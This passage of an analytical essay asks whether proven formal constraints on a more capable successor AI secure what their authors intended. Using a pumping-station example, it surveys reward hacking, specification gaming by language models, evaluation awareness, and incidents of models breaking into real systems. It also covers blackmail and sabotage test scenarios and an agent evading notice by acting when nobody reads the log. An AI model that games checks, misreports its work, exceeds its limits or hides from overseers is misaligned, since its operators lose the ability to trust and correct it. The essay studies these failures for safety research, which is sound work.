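So far I(a) has been either true or false, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a well-known reason to doubt that intentions are so definite. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it may or may not ban bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls these debatable cases a "penumbra" around the rule's core of settled meaning.

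*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), calls this feature of rules "open texture" and attributes it to imprecise language and to rule-makers' inability to foresee every combination of facts. Because of that inability, their aims are partly unsettled too. The people who made the park rule chose peace and quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they never weighed it against children's play with electric toy cars. There is no hidden fact about what they intended for toy cars, and whoever settles the question later makes the aim more definite than it was.

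This is a serious problem for the definition. The worry about a capable successor is that it will find actions nobody foresaw, and Hart's account suggests that the aims behind the constraint may not cover those actions. If so, people who call such an action a violation are making a new decision while presenting it as one already made.

Writing the rule as a formula leaves the uncertainty about I unchanged. It does remove the penumbra from C, because every action now either satisfies the formula or doesn't. But Hart describes the drawback of fixing the meaning of terms this way, which is that it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

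The objection is right about some cases, but it fails when an unforeseen action has an outcome that the rule's writers had already decided about. A rule against killing, for example, doesn't need to list weapons. The operators never thought of valve W, but they had considered water at 8 bar in old pipes and decided against it. Hart allows for such cases when he discusses laws that require a "fair rate" for a vital service. He notes that a price high enough to hold the public to ransom "would defeat any possible aim" of regulating prices, however little the legislators had settled about ordinary prices.

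Other cases at the station are undecided. Suppose a street catches fire while the tanks are low, and the successor has the fire service's controller open V for two minutes at 8 bar. The operators wanted to protect the pipes but had never weighed a burst pipe against a burning street, and they might well disagree. Or suppose the successor holds V open at 4.9 bar for a month, and the joints slowly wear out. The operators chose 5 bar with sudden bursts in mind and had no view about wear.

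A workable test is to describe the outcome to the people who wrote the constraint and ask whether they wrote it to prevent that. If they all say yes, the action is a violation. If they disagree, or say they had never considered such an outcome, the case is undecided. It is best to ask before anything goes wrong, because people who have seen the harm will readily believe they had always meant to forbid whatever caused it.

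The Wi-Fi attack passes this test easily. Gregory's scheme probably passes too, though nobody could ask Congress. Hand relied on committee reports that described the exception's purpose as keeping tax from interfering with ordinary business transactions. The Board differed from Hand mainly on whether purpose could count against such detailed wording, and much less on what the purpose was.

Courts often mean something slightly different by purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law from what its drafters had in mind. Lon Fuller, who disputed Hart's example, was concerned with the first. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but keeping it out would serve no sensible purpose. This is the same kind of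 case as the harmless opening of V that the gate blocks because S is faulty. For a parent, the relevant intent is what the people who wrote the constraint wanted. Their intent is easier to establish if they are three operators who can answer questions than if they are a legislature, or a large company whose departments wanted different things from the same constraint.

The argument about successors needs only clear cases. If the successor can take even one action that satisfies the formula, serves the successor's goal well, and produces an outcome that every author would have rejected, then the certificate has failed to secure what they wanted. This is true however many other actions are debatable, just as a bus is clearly a vehicle even if we are unsure about roller skates.

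The undecided cases matter more for measuring the gap. A critic who counts every surprising action as a violation will find far more violations in the same system than a defender who counts only outcomes discussed beforehand.

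## The nearest unblocked strategy

A gap does harm only if the successor has a reason to use it. The successor at the pumping station could satisfy the formula and still burst the town's pipes in many ways, but it will ignore those that gain it nothing. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry by the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that others will be among its best options. When a prohibition blocks the action an agent would have chosen, the agent will often take the most similar action that the prohibition doesn't cover.

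### An AI that wants people to be happy

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined by the state of people's brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which "the AI administers heroin to humans".

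The AI gets slightly smarter and turns to cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the list of banned substances, so it considers inventing a new one. They manage to define a category that covers forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to do this, and then to pay humans to do it. They penalise those plans too, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. Eventually, when it is capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

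The story makes generous assumptions. The programmers see each plan before the AI acts on it, and for most of the story the AI lets them change its goal. Yudkowsky grants these points to show that patching can fail even so. In general form, one round goes like this:

1. Under the utility function U_i (the AI's scoring of outcomes), the best available option is X_i, which the programmers don't want.
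2. They write a penalty P_i, which is −100 for the events they have in mind and 0 for everything else. The new utility is U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i.
3. The best option is now X_i*, which looks fine.
4. As the AI becomes more capable, its options widen. The best option under U_{i+1} is now X_{i+1}, which differs from X_i just enough to escape P_i.

Between steps 3 and 4 the patch appears to have worked, and any test at that point would agree.

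The AI picks the option with the highest score, without measuring how similar the options are. "Nearest" is a prediction about where the high scores will be. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that because the AI was attempting X_i, X_i probably scored well, and options close to it probably score well too. The penalty lowers scores only inside its boundary, so options just outside keep the scores they had.

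### Tic-tac-toe and chess

Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold together:

- The agent is searching for something, usually for actions with certain consequences. If X leads to the goal and X is off limits, a similar action may lead there too.
- The domain is rich, meaning that nobody can be certain of having described all of X's relevant neighbours.
- Nobody has an exact statement of what people value in that domain.

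Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. Suppose an agent must not play in the centre. Of the eight winning lines, four pass through the centre, three through each corner and two through each of the other squares. Anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square is on as many winning lines as the centre. The agent will still play somewhere else, but the person who wrote the ban knows every square it could choose.

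Chess is too complicated to check in this way, but it fails the third condition. Human players can't identify the winning moves with certainty, yet the rules define a win exactly. A program that aims at a win doesn't need an ever-growing list of bad moves. Yudkowsky allows an exception for a program too weak to pursue the win properly. If an early chess program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board, banning that might well lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

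The pumping station meets all three conditions. The planner searches for ways to fill the tanks, the town contains valves and controllers that the operators never listed, and the operators had no formula for what they intended. A station with only one valve and one sensor would be more like tic-tac-toe.

People tend to underestimate the third condition because their concepts are compact. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules that are safe to eat is extremely complicated to describe. "Do X, but not the weird, worthless kinds of X" sounds simple for the same reason. Yudkowsky accepts that it would be simple for an agent that already had a complete concept of what is worthless to people. For any other agent, a few patches or a set of labelled examples would probably leave out parts of the concept.

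### Displacement under a hard constraint

The heroin story uses penalties, whereas the rule about V is a side constraint, which no gain can outweigh. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on how AI systems exploit the measures used to train and select them, notes that hard constraints can remove an exploit more directly than softer pressures. For example, an agent that cannot inspect stored answers cannot cheat by reading them, though there may be other ways for it to cheat.

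With a side constraint, the successor chooses the highest-scoring action in the set {a : C(a)}. On the evening when the main is at 8 bar and the tanks are low, suppose its main options score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Score f(a) | Satisfies the formula, C(a)? | Respects the intent, I(a)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open V at 8 bar | 100 | No | No |
| Open W at 8 bar | 99 | Yes | No |
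| Wait for the pressure to fall, then open V | 60 | Yes | Yes |

With the constraint, the successor opens W instead of V, and the town's pipes still get water at 8 bar. It might score 1 point less because the bypass is narrower. The operators expected their rule to lower its score by 40 points, the difference between filling the tanks now and waiting.

If the search finds the best permitted action and there are no ties, the successor takes a letter-compliant violation exactly when:

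(highest f(a) where C(a) is true and I(a) is false) > (highest f(a) where both are true)

Here that is 99 > 60. The number of loopholes makes no difference by itself. The successor would still wait for the pressure to fall if it had a thousand loopholes worth 50 points each, but it would use a single one worth 61. The operators therefore have to bring the value of the best remaining loophole below 60. If they only weld W shut, and having the fire service's controller open V scores 97, the successor will do that instead.

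If V were the only way to let in high-pressure water, the constraint would work better than a weak penalty. With a penalty of 30, V would still be worth 70, which is more than waiting, so the successor would choose V. The constraint would make the successor wait however much V was worth. Once W is available, the successor opens W whether V is subject to a penalty of 30, a penalty of a million or a hard constraint.

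The displacement comes from the constraint and the goal together, so a constraint that works causes just as much of it without a proof. If the operators install the same gate without a proof and the code is correct, the successor faces the same choice between 99 and 60 and opens W. If the code has a bug that lets some forbidden commands through, a successor that finds the bug can open V and score 100. If its assumptions hold, a proof rules out the bug and guarantees that the gate will refuse V, but it doesn't change what W is worth.

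The replacement can also be worse than the original. If the bypass feeds the oldest streets, the rule about V causes the same water to flow through weaker pipes.

A sceptic can fairly object that the conclusion depends on W's invented score of 99. If W needed an expensive pump and scored 55, the successor would wait and the rule would succeed. The argument for a high score is that V scored 100 because it let cheap water from the main into the tanks, and any other opening between the main and the town has the same advantage. Some forbidden actions have no such substitute, and a constraint on those may fully achieve its purpose.

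### What happened after real patches

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested Eurisko as a real case. Douglas Lenat wrote the program at Stanford to discover rules of thumb, and in 1981 he entered a tournament of the game Traveller with a fleet designed with its help. Players had a trillion credits to spend on futuristic warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. One rule said that a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect.

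The rules also required each fleet to keep some ships out of the battle to carry fuel. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) explains that his fleet used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The rules explicitly allowed such swaps, though other players had made them only in desperation. The fleet won, and the organisers made swaps slower for 1982. Lenat reports that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. This trick is close to the first, since both get a damaged ship out of the front line.

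The 1982 fleet as a whole differed substantially from its predecessor. Lenat reports in *EURISKO*, a companion article, that the mainstay of the 1981 fleet was a slow, heavily armoured ship, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. The 1982 fleet also won. The case is therefore better evidence that a search will find another loophole than that the new loophole will resemble the old one. The inequality above doesn't require any resemblance, and the operators would be no better off if the successor's substitute for V were nothing like V.

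Eurisko also had a lot of help. Lenat reviewed its results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, threw out rules that looked wrong, and credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. Most of the detail comes from Lenat, though the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* also reports the 1981 victory. After Lenat's death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code had turned up in a Stanford archive, and another user has since run it. This shows that the program existed, but not how much of either fleet it designed.

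Newer cases involve reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most told by the researchers involved. In one, Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with no outer boundary. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, so the seekers never saw them. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle to force them out through the enclosing wall, where the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers in turn learned to ride on top of boxes to the hiders' shelters.

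Agents that fought battles in the computer game StarCraft II found another two exploits. They earned rewards for damaging enemy shields, which regenerate, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. Dharna and colleagues say that after a patch the agents broke the simulator instead, by running out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. But Jakob Foerster, who describes this second exploit, places it in the first experiments without extra rewards for intermediate progress, so it may have had little to do with the patch.

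Sometimes one patch is enough. An agent playing Pokémon Red got a reward for every screen that looked new, so it stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept changing the screen. Its designer raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent explored the rest of the map. Exploring now earned more reward than anything else the agent could find, so the best permitted option was also the intended one.

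### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on the Arbital entry. He largely accepted the argument but took it as a reason to reject agents that maximise an explicit goal minus penalties for the bad solutions their designers have thought of. He wrote that such an agent "looks totally doomed" for many reasons besides this one. He expected reasonable people to work on other designs, so he didn't expect this problem to matter much. In his view, people who want something they cannot define explicitly should build a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined.

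Yudkowsky had trouble finding where he and Christiano disagreed, and suggested that it was over whether advanced agents would "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought they would. Christiano preferred approval agents, which do what their overseer would rate most highly, but Yudkowsky bet that these would also maximise something once somebody worked out their design in more detail.

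At the station, an approval agent would help in proportion to how well the operators understood its plans. Suppose the successor's scores are the operators' ratings of its plans. If they read only that the tanks will be full by midnight at low cost, they might give the plan 99 without learning that it uses W. If they see that it sends water at 8 bar through the bypass, they might give it 5, and the successor would choose to wait, which scores 60. But the operators wanted a proof because they could not follow everything the successor would devise.

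Christiano's forecast about designers has not held up well in research on reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues write that when agents exploit a reward, researchers typically have to revise the reward, rethink the task or find further constraints that rule the exploit out. Much of that work concerns games, where recovering from a bad patch requires little more than another training run, and Christiano may still be right about what careful people would do with a dangerous system. But a parent that asks for a certificate has less freedom. Even if it can avoid an explicit goal, it needs an explicit constraint, because a proof has to be about some formula.

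### Learning the rule behind the patches

Armstrong considers a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a patch against breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. The owner then adds patches for blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases, and later for black ones with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong proposes that the robot should treat the patches as examples, work out what they have in common, and stop breaking vases of any kind. The robot has to generalize somewhat even to follow the first patch, which covers white vases everywhere and in every light.

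One reader thought the patches unrealistic, because a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking other things is allowed, and people who write patches know enough to make them fairly general. Armstrong's patches were only meant to illustrate the point. The heroin story is a better reply to this objection, because its programmers do generalise, first to any psychoactive drug and then to any machine, and the AI still finds something outside the category.

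Armstrong also poses a much harder test. The robot gets patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying the orders of drunk humans. Armstrong leaves open whether it could infer from these that it shouldn't imprison small children, and mentions the risk that it will learn "Manipulate the human" instead. Each patch addresses something a person objected to, so a robot could fit them all by preventing objections, for example by hiding the pieces of a broken vase.

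Another reader was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Someone replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If humans give the reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is simpler than any account of what they care about. Armstrong appears to have commented later that he no longer really agrees with the post.

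If the station's operators showed a learner the cases of valve W, the offline sensor and the fire service's controller, it might well learn the rule "keep high-pressure water out of the town's pipes", which would improve on the formula about V. They could then ask for a certificate that the successor never takes an action the learned rule rejects. The gap would be the harmful actions that the rule mistakenly accepts, and the planner would still take the highest-scoring one if it scored above 60.

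Searches do find such mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe a system that Samvelyan and colleagues built to search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A learned classifier judged the answers. Some of the prompts were so unusual that the classifier labeled safe answers unsafe, and the collection filled up with attacks that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to fool.

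## Why greater capability matters

The station's old controller never opened the bypass valve W because it had no planner that could consider W. The worry is that a successor with a wider or better search will find ways its parent missed to obey a constraint's wording while defeating its purpose. A short calculation shows why this is plausible, but it leaves out equally important factors.

### One option in a million

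Suppose that one certified action in a million is a letter-compliant violation, and that an agent looks at certified actions picked at random, each pick independent of the rest. Write p for the fraction of violations and n for the number of picks. A single pick misses with probability 1 − p, and all n picks miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

P(the search meets at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

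When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), so the result depends almost entirely on pn, the average number of violations in a search of this size.

| Options searched, n | Average number met, pn | Probability of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A successor that tries ten million options will almost certainly find a violation of its parent's rule, even though the parent would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong when it checked the rule by trying 1,000.

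But a wider search can find more violations without becoming more likely to choose one. Suppose violations and other actions have the same distribution of scores. Each of the n picks is then equally likely to score highest, so the top scorer is a violation with probability p, which is one in a million however large n becomes.

So capability matters only if violations are unusually common among the high scores. They are at the station. When the main is at 8 bar, W scores 99, while waiting, the best intended action, scores 60. Suppose a fraction q of certified actions are violations that score above 60. Each of these beats every intended action, so an agent that searches n options chooses a violation with probability at least 1 − (1 − q)^n. If one violation in ten scores above 60, q is one in ten million, and a search of ten million options ends in a violation at least 63% of the time.

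Real planners don't pick at random either. A planner at the station can start from the goal and look for openings that join the main to the tanks. There are few of these, and W is one. If a directed search looked at only 1,000 options, but each had a one in a hundred chance of being a violation, it would find at least one violation with probability 99.996%. That is about the same as for the random search of ten million, so the number of options searched is a poor measure of capability. Direction can also help the operators. A planner that started from their usual methods might never reach W, and a parent could limit the search in some such way.

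The calculation also holds the intended actions fixed, but a better planner improves those too. It might find that running a neighbouring district's pumps for ten minutes brings the main below 5 bar. It could then open V properly, score 99.5, and leave W alone. Greater capability can raise the score of the best violation or the best intended action, so supporting the premise requires a reason to expect the violation to score higher.

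### When a measure leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives such a reason for goals. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L quantities that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, a state s is possible only if R(s) ≤ 0, where R also rises with every quantity. At the limit, increasing one quantity therefore requires decreasing another. Each quantity has a minimum value. A robot maximizes a proxy, which is a score that rises with some of the quantities and does not depend on the others.

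Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every quantity that the proxy ignores has fallen to its floor. If an ignored quantity were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a quantity in the proxy. The proxy would then go up, so the state would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content, with four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With floors of 0 and a starting point chosen for illustration, the optimisation could go like this:

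| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Increasing the proxy helps at first, because the system began with too little revenue, but later it leaves the person worse off than at the start. Anyone who watched only the first half would have concluded that the proxy was good.

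In this example the floors limit the damage. The second theorem gives the conditions under which there is no such limit. For every level of utility u, the states that are possible and worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, optimising any proxy that ignores something will drive utility down to any given level or below, however low, provided that an ignored quantity has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some proxy and some path avoid this outcome. The result does not depend on the choice of algorithm.

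The successor's goal covers full tanks and cheap electricity but not the condition of the pipes, so it is a proxy of this kind. Adding a proven constraint rules out some of the possible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one side constraint, under which the robot must keep every quantity the proxy leaves out exactly at its starting value. If the proxy measures utility with those quantities held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility, and the problem disappears. They doubt that anyone could impose this constraint reliably, since the omitted quantities are numerous and mostly unknown. The rule about V is much weaker, because it fixes only one command and the state of the pipes can still change.

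The theorems don't cover constraints that protect only part of what the goal ignores. They also assume that the robot can always trade an ignored quantity for one in the proxy, but a constraint can remove such trades. At a station with V as its only valve, for example, damaging the pipes would bring in no extra water. Only the step in the first proof still applies, which is that if a permitted trade remains, a strong enough optimiser gains by making it. The theorems don't establish how strong it has to be, because they describe where optimisation ends up and not how soon it gets there.

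### Cars that stopped on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early study of the effect of capability, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards across four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then scored the agents on the intended goals. As a stand-in for capability, they mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by factors of between a hundred and ten thousand.

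In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars into the traffic, slowing the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the motorway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed went up. Average commute time also went up, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

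The intended score fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size. Choosing the top scorer would produce a sudden fall, because parking on the ramp is a different plan from merging, and it outscores merging as soon as the agent can find and carry out that plan. A parent that extended the trend from tests of smaller systems would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the change by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

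Four of the nine flawed rewards did no such harm. In Riverraid, one reward encouraged the agent to stay alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned them more of the points that Pan and colleagues cared about. (Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.) One of the five harmful cases is also debatable. The larger networks gave diabetic patients more insulin and reduced their risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counted as harmful because it cost more than a poorer patient might choose to pay, but many patients would consider it better treatment.

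These were small networks, each built for a single task, and none had to obey a rule. The experiment supports the limited claim that growing capability can turn a harmless flaw into a harmful one with little warning.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Most agents now run on language models, which start out knowing a great deal about people. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which such a model can score well by doing something its users plainly don't want. In the sales setting, the model can reach its quota on the last day of the quarter only by logging invalid sales. In the data-entry setting, one task file is empty, and a script checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then made up a summary of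 an article it had never seen.

Two more settings use programming problems, easy and hard, with one test that expects a wrong answer. In another setting, a customer-service model can withhold its rating link from an angry customer. In another, an email assistant can tell its user to ignore a message recommending a different assistant. The last two settings use multiple-choice questions that attach a high score to a wrong or unethical answer.

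Every leading model in the comparison gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These models all date from 2025, so the differences between developers are probably due more to how each company trained its models than to how capable the models were.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already trained on reasoning written by two models that had been through reinforcement learning. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, and much of the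 training had used coding problems.

Part of the rise comes from greater ability. Some earlier models got too little done in settings such as data entry to have a chance to cheat, so their clean record there was partly due to incompetence. A parent should expect the same problem with its own records, which will look the same whether an agent was unable to find the gap or left it alone.

Longer reasoning during use had a weaker effect. All six models in this test gamed more at "high" reasoning effort than at "low", but the margins of error overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. In the sales setting, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales when they reasoned longer, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning.

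These results are only weak evidence against the search calculation, which predicts that considering more options makes violations more likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately made the exploits easy enough for both weak and strong models to carry out. A model needs little search to think of logging an invalid sale. The results therefore measure how willing models are to exploit an obvious gap, and provide little evidence about whether a better search finds hidden gaps.

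Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. When they explicitly told the models not to use a particular exploit, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely done it anyway. In the sales setting, gaming almost vanished. They add that in real use nobody would know every exploit to forbid.

### Models of late 2026

Newer figures are sparse and cover only Anthropic's models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published days after Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, reports results from an unfinished benchmark that offers models tempting shortcuts, and calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model.

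On those numbers, the newest and most capable model games least, the reverse of what the premise would suggest. On a task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 often detects that it is in a test without such a line, its low average may partly reflect that.

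Anthropic's own measurements, quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, suggest that awareness of being tested is often linked to a model's choices. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a real choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

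Behaviour outside the tests is less reassuring. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for an evaluation, broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The pumping station's operators fear something close to the second fault.

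A single benchmark is weak evidence of a trend. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The fairest reading is that measured rates of obvious gaming have fallen in Anthropic's newest model, but that nobody has yet shown whether the fall holds when the model has no reason to suspect a test.

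### Knowing what the rule was for

A critic could argue that more capable systems should take rules less literally than weak ones, because the capability that finds valve W also lets the successor see what the rule about V was for. A current language model, given the formula and a sentence about old pipes, could probably list the bypass, the offline sensor and the fire service's controller within seconds. Yudkowsky made an exception for agents that already have a complete concept of what people find worthless, and language models are much closer to having that concept than anything that existed when he wrote.

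This is right about understanding, but an agent can understand a purpose without serving it. Learning that the operators would object to W changes the successor's choice only if W's score depends on what the operators want.

The score can depend on it indirectly. If the operators would lock the bypass for a month after finding out that the successor had opened W tonight, the successor would lose a month of cheap water, so it may decide to wait. But an agent that cares about the lock and not about the pipes can also avoid the lock by opening W at three in the morning, when nobody reads the log. The better it understands the operators, the better it can judge what they will notice. Likewise, Evelyn Gregory's advisers may have understood what Congress was trying to do.

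Some agents do seem to violate constraints knowingly. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, ODCV-Bench, in which agents under pressure to meet a performance target recognised that they were violating a constraint and carried on. peralice noticed that Fable 5.2 had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what its solution was doing. peralice reads this as lying. It could also be a careless error, but a model that had only misunderstood the task would have no particular reason to misreport its answer.

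Capability alone doesn't determine whether a system cares about the intent behind a constraint. Developers train language models towards some behaviours and away from others, and a model that already understands the operators' purpose may be easier to train to care about it. Experiments can test whether such training works and how widely.

### Training a model to care about intent

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used three fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in an average of 22% of runs. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

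They then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged the assistant to reason about its ethics and values, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant again resisted in these transcripts, but now gave its reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A very different set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, worked just as well with a small fraction of the text. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the test.

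Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on imitations of the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Yet in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those imitations. A parent that trains its successor on known cases can therefore produce one that passes the parent's tests but is not much safer elsewhere. Such training discourages particular violations without reducing the successor's tendency to exploit the rest of the gap between the constraint's wording and its purpose.

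Other experiments give partial support. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The last result matters because successors may well be larger than the systems their predecessors could test. But each fault already had a public benchmark, which would not exist for a loophole nobody has thought of.

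OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less hopeful results. OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

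Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, who looked for exceptions and found some. They had themselves noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also say they neither claim nor believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards when training encourages it.

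That last limit matters for the pumping station because blackmail is an obvious wrong, whereas opening W is ordinary plumbing that happens to defeat a rule's purpose. A successor trained hard to fill tanks cheaply has practised finding such actions. A parent may also struggle to check what its successor is aiming at. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes reveals less about why it acts.

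A successor that does very well on tests can still cause harm over many evenings. Suppose training reduced its chance of opening W to 1% on each evening when the main is high and the tanks are low, and suppose the evenings were independent. The search formula applies again, with p as 0.01 and n as the number of such evenings. The chance that the successor has opened W at least once is 50% after 69 of them and 95% after 300. Assuming independence may overstate the risk, since a successor that cares about the pipes on one evening will probably care about them on the next, but it may also understate the risk, because a successor that has found a reason to open W once will have the same reason every time.

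## What AI systems do with exact formal statements

Records of capable agents working under proven constraints would make such estimates much firmer. The closest available evidence comes from AI systems that are asked to satisfy machine-checked statements, for example by proving a theorem or by writing and verifying a program.

The successor at the pumping station aims to fill the tanks, and the formula about valve V is an obstacle to that goal, whereas a theorem prover's goal is to prove the statement itself. Most of the systems below were not looking for a loophole. When a statement was weaker than intended, the system proved it because that was the statement it had. The evidence therefore bears much more on how often exact statements miss their authors' intent, and whether anyone is warned when they do, than on how hard a successor would search for a loophole.

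### Erdős problem 124

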